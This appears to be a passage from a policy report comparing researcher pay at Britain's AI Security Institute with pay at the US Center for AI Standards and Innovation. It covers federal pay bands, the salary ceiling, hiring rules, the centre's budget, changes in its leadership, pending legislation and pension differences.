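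Deserranno (2019) found something different in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, an experiment in rural Uganda. A charity was recruiting village health promoters, a new job that people there knew little about, and Deserranno varied what potential applicants heard about likely earnings. Promising more money attracted more applicants but put off the most public-spirited ones, who took it as a sign that the job did less for the community. This mattered because the public-spirited recruits performed better and stayed longer.

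Neither job is much like AI research. The recruits worked in poor rural areas for small sums, and none had to turn down a £315,000 salary to do so. The Ugandan result also depended on applicants using pay to guess what an unfamiliar job involved, whereas a machine-learning researcher can read AISI's published work and talk to its staff. More importantly, AISI could raise its Level 6 salary by half and still pay £120,000 less than the midpoint of Anthropic's range. Anyone who turned down an offer like that to join AISI would still be giving up a lot of money, so a rise that large is unlikely to fill the institute with people who came for the money.

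## What the US CAISI and other government AI bodies pay

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's nearest American counterpart, pays its best researchers about as much as AISI does, without a special allowance. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency within the US Commerce Department. Like AISI, it tests advanced models for abilities that threaten national security.

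CAISI offered a research scientist $120,579 to $195,200 in December 2025, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) listed a similar post in February at $121,785 to $197,200, or about £91,600 to £148,300 at the assumed rate of $1.33 to the pound. The bottom of that range falls within AISI's Level 4, and the top is slightly above Level 7.

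### How NIST arrives at the salary

Most federal agencies pay their staff on the General Schedule, a scale with 15 grades. NIST instead sorts jobs into career paths, such as science and engineering, and gives each path a few pay bands wider than the usual grades. CAISI hires its researchers into bands IV and V. For a research scientist in band IV, NIST asks for a year's experience at the equivalent of grade 12 and a record of peer-reviewed research. Band V requires a year at the equivalent of grade 14 and experience designing and leading studies of AI systems.

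NIST then adds a percentage for location, which is 33.94% in Washington (NIST, 2026) and 46.34% in San Francisco (NIST, 2026). A base salary of $90,925 therefore becomes $121,785 in Washington, the bottom of CAISI's advertised range, or $133,060 in San Francisco.

CAISI's range stops at $197,200 because of a legal limit. Salary and location addition together cannot exceed Level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior political appointees, and the Office of Personnel Management's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026) lists Level IV at that amount. The same limit applies outside AI. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026), the three highest steps for staff around Dallas are all $197,200.

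The small rise between CAISI's two adverts matches the 1% federal pay increase in OPM's *January 2026 Pay Adjustments*. There may be no rise in 2027. *Lawmakers call on leadership to override Trump's planned pay freeze* (Wagner, 2026) reports that President Trump planned to freeze civilian pay, with an increase only for law enforcement. Members of both parties asked congressional leaders for at least 3.8% for everyone. A 3.8% rise in the pay ceiling would add about $7,500.

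The ceiling reduces pay most for senior staff in San Francisco. Someone who earns $147,230 before the location addition just reaches the ceiling in Washington. In San Francisco, the same person would earn about $215,500 without the ceiling, so they lose roughly $18,300 of an addition meant to reflect the local job market. San Francisco is also where CAISI most needs to compete, since OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there.

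### Faster hiring, with conditions

CAISI fills these posts under direct-hire authority, which federal agencies can use when they face a severe shortage of candidates. NIST does not have to score and rank applicants, and the usual preference for veterans does not apply. Everyone who meets the minimum qualifications is referred to the hiring manager. Direct-hire authority addresses the same problem as AISI's exemptions from open competition, but it does not raise the salary.

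These jobs are less secure than people might expect from government. NIST can extend a research scientist's appointment for up to four years without a new competition. It may also impose a one-year trial period, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person advances the public interest. The risk of losing the job after a year matters more to someone who has given up unvested lab shares than to someone coming from a university.

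CAISI also recruits from a smaller pool than AISI does. The December post was open only to US citizens. For a separate job assessing what AI models can do in cyber attacks, NIST required applicants to already hold a top-secret clearance, which rules out most people at AI companies whatever the salary.

### A new name and the same budget

The Trump administration renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) uses the new name, as did the agency itself in November in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The change is consistent with an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the government, which Dinner (2026) described from inside NASA in *We are getting a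 lot of pressure from the administrator himself*.

CAISI's budget did not increase when it was renamed. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It received the same amount in each of the previous two years. If CAISI spent all of it on salaries at the ceiling, it could employ about 50 people, with nothing left for benefits or computing. AISI has more than 100 technical staff. If CAISI raised salaries without a bigger budget, it would have to employ fewer researchers.

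CAISI's leadership has been unstable too. The director appointed in April 2026 lost the job within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. The next month, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office.

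Some critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress unwelcome findings. Others think that being closer to the president might bring CAISI more prominence and money. Either way, the arrangement affects recruitment, because independent research is part of what a government institute can offer in place of a lab salary. NIST lists writing research publications among a CAISI scientist's duties, but the Associated Press reported that by November the center had stopped publishing its research, though NIST released a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks later that month.

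Pay probably explains only some of the departures. The government dismissed one director within days, which a higher pay ceiling would not have prevented. But pay does affect who will replace the people who left. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that the experts who test models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted CAISI to attract talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Appointments of up to four years suit that plan, particularly for people who have already made money at a lab.

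The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* describes the government as "structurally unable" to meet its need for AI expertise. It puts the top of federal pay at around $250,000, a fraction of what industry pays even typical AI specialists. In October 2026, a Federal News Network commentary, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it*, called for the government to start rebuilding its expertise immediately.

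### Paying above the ceiling

NIST can already pay some staff above the ceiling. Under U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, it can appoint up to 15 scientists, engineers and other professionals outside the normal pay rules, with pay limited to the Vice President's salary. The 15 places are for the whole of NIST, which also works on bioscience and advanced communications, among other subjects, and the power expires in August 2027. It is unclear whether CAISI has ever used one of these places. The salaries in its job adverts go no higher than the ordinary ceiling, so it was evidently not offering the higher pay for those jobs.

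Using the power would be cheap. If CAISI had all 15 places and paid each person $250,000 instead of $197,200, the extra salaries would cost $792,000 a year, about 8% of its budget. A $250,000 salary would still be well below the midpoint of Anthropic's London range for alignment researchers, which is about $419,000 at the same exchange rate. The raise would help most with candidates who want the job but cannot quite afford to take it.

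The government has another pay scale for senior scientific posts. Agencies with an approved appraisal system can pay up to $228,000, and others up to $209,600, according to OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026). CAISI's research adverts do not use that scale either.

Several bills would go further:

- The House bill to put CAISI into law, U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would authorize $20 million a year. It would also let the center hire up to 15 technical experts at high executive rates, according to a summary in PRIA's *AI Security and Innovation Act*.
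- Another bill before the U.S. Congress, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026, would double NIST's existing 15 places to 30 and keep the power in force until the end of 2035.
- A broader House draft would give CAISI $300 million over three years and let it pay experts more than the usual government limits, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

None of these appears to have become law. The House science committee approved the first bill unanimously in June, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought it too small. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), he proposed raising the budget to $100 million a year and removing the limit on the number of experts, then withdrew both amendments because the right figures were not yet clear. The budget increase was the more important proposal, because fifteen highly paid experts would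 take up a large share of a $10 million budget but a small share of a $100 million one.

Congress could also leave CAISI out. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises a later bill that gives most of its responsibilities to a new Commerce Department official and never mentions CAISI. The bill also omits the earlier draft's special pay power. The post links this to a longer pattern of neglect, citing the recent departures of Chris Fall and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

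### An allowance or a high salary band

AISI needs an allowance to match what CAISI pays under ordinary US government rules. The base salary at AISI's Level 7 is £76,475, or about $101,700, which is $20,000 below the bottom of CAISI's range. The allowance more than closes that gap. CAISI relies instead on high pay bands that also cover other NIST scientists, so it is less likely to face complaints about unequal pay within a grade.

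The American method is also better for pensions. Federal rules treat the location addition as part of basic pay, so a CAISI researcher's whole salary generally counts towards the federal pension, whereas AISI does not count its allowance towards pensions. But researchers normally need five years of federal service, at CAISI or elsewhere, to qualify for the main federal pension.

AISI has much more freedom than CAISI to set high pay for its most senior staff. Its Chief Research Officer's advertised salary starts at about $306,000, 55% above CAISI's ceiling. AISI needs government approval for such an offer, but to exceed its ceiling CAISI must obtain one of NIST's few special positions, use a different pay scale or wait for Congress to change the law. AISI's advantage is smaller for ordinary researchers, because it has not raised its advertised pay totals, while CAISI's range rose by 1% this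 year.

The European Union's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, pays staff on the EU's common pay grades instead of using either method. Some are permanent officials and others are temporary or contract staff. They pay income tax on their salaries to the EU instead of to a national government, so their gross pay is not directly comparable with a salary in London or Washington.

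The table covers only Britain and the United States, not the EU AI Office or AI bodies in Canada, Singapore, Japan and France. It uses AISI's autumn 2026 terms, CAISI's 2026 pay bands and the assumed exchange rate of $1.33 to the pound.

| Post | Local salary | In sterling | Pension | Length of appointment | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI Level 7, London | £145,000 | £145,000 | Counts only the £76,475 base | Varies by post | Has hired at least one American |
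| CAISI bands IV–V, Washington | $121,785–$197,200 | £91,600–£148,300 | Generally counts the whole salary | Extendable for up to four years | US citizens |
| CAISI bands IV–V, San Francisco | $133,060–$197,200 | £100,000–£148,300 | Generally counts the whole salary | Extendable for up to four years | US citizens |

### Level 7 against the top of CAISI's range

On salary alone, CAISI's best-paid researcher earns about £3,300 more than an AISI researcher at Level 7, a difference of 2.3%. Exchange rate changes could easily reverse the difference, since the two salaries would be equal if the pound rose to $1.36.

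Living costs matter more. CAISI's lead disappears if the American city is 2.3% more expensive than London. If San Francisco were 20% more expensive, the $197,200 salary would buy what about £123,600 buys in London, which is less than AISI pays at the bottom of Level 6. If Washington were 10% cheaper than London, the same salary would be worth about £164,700. These percentages are only illustrations, but the value of CAISI's offer depends heavily on where the researcher lives, because the pay ceiling is the same in San Francisco and Washington.

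The comparison also depends on what labs pay locally. AISI's Level 7 pay is 46% of the midpoint of Anthropic's salary range for alignment researchers in London. If that midpoint were the same in San Francisco after currency conversion, CAISI's top salary would be 47% of it. If the San Francisco midpoint were 20% higher, CAISI's top salary would be 39% of it. CAISI competes much better with Google DeepMind on salary, since its maximum is near the top of DeepMind's US range for a research scientist, before bonus and equity.

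Few people can choose between the two governments. A British researcher without US citizenship cannot take the CAISI job, but AISI can hire Americans such as Xander Davies. For an American willing to move, AISI offers a salary close to CAISI's maximum, a larger institute and, at the most senior levels, the chance to earn much more.
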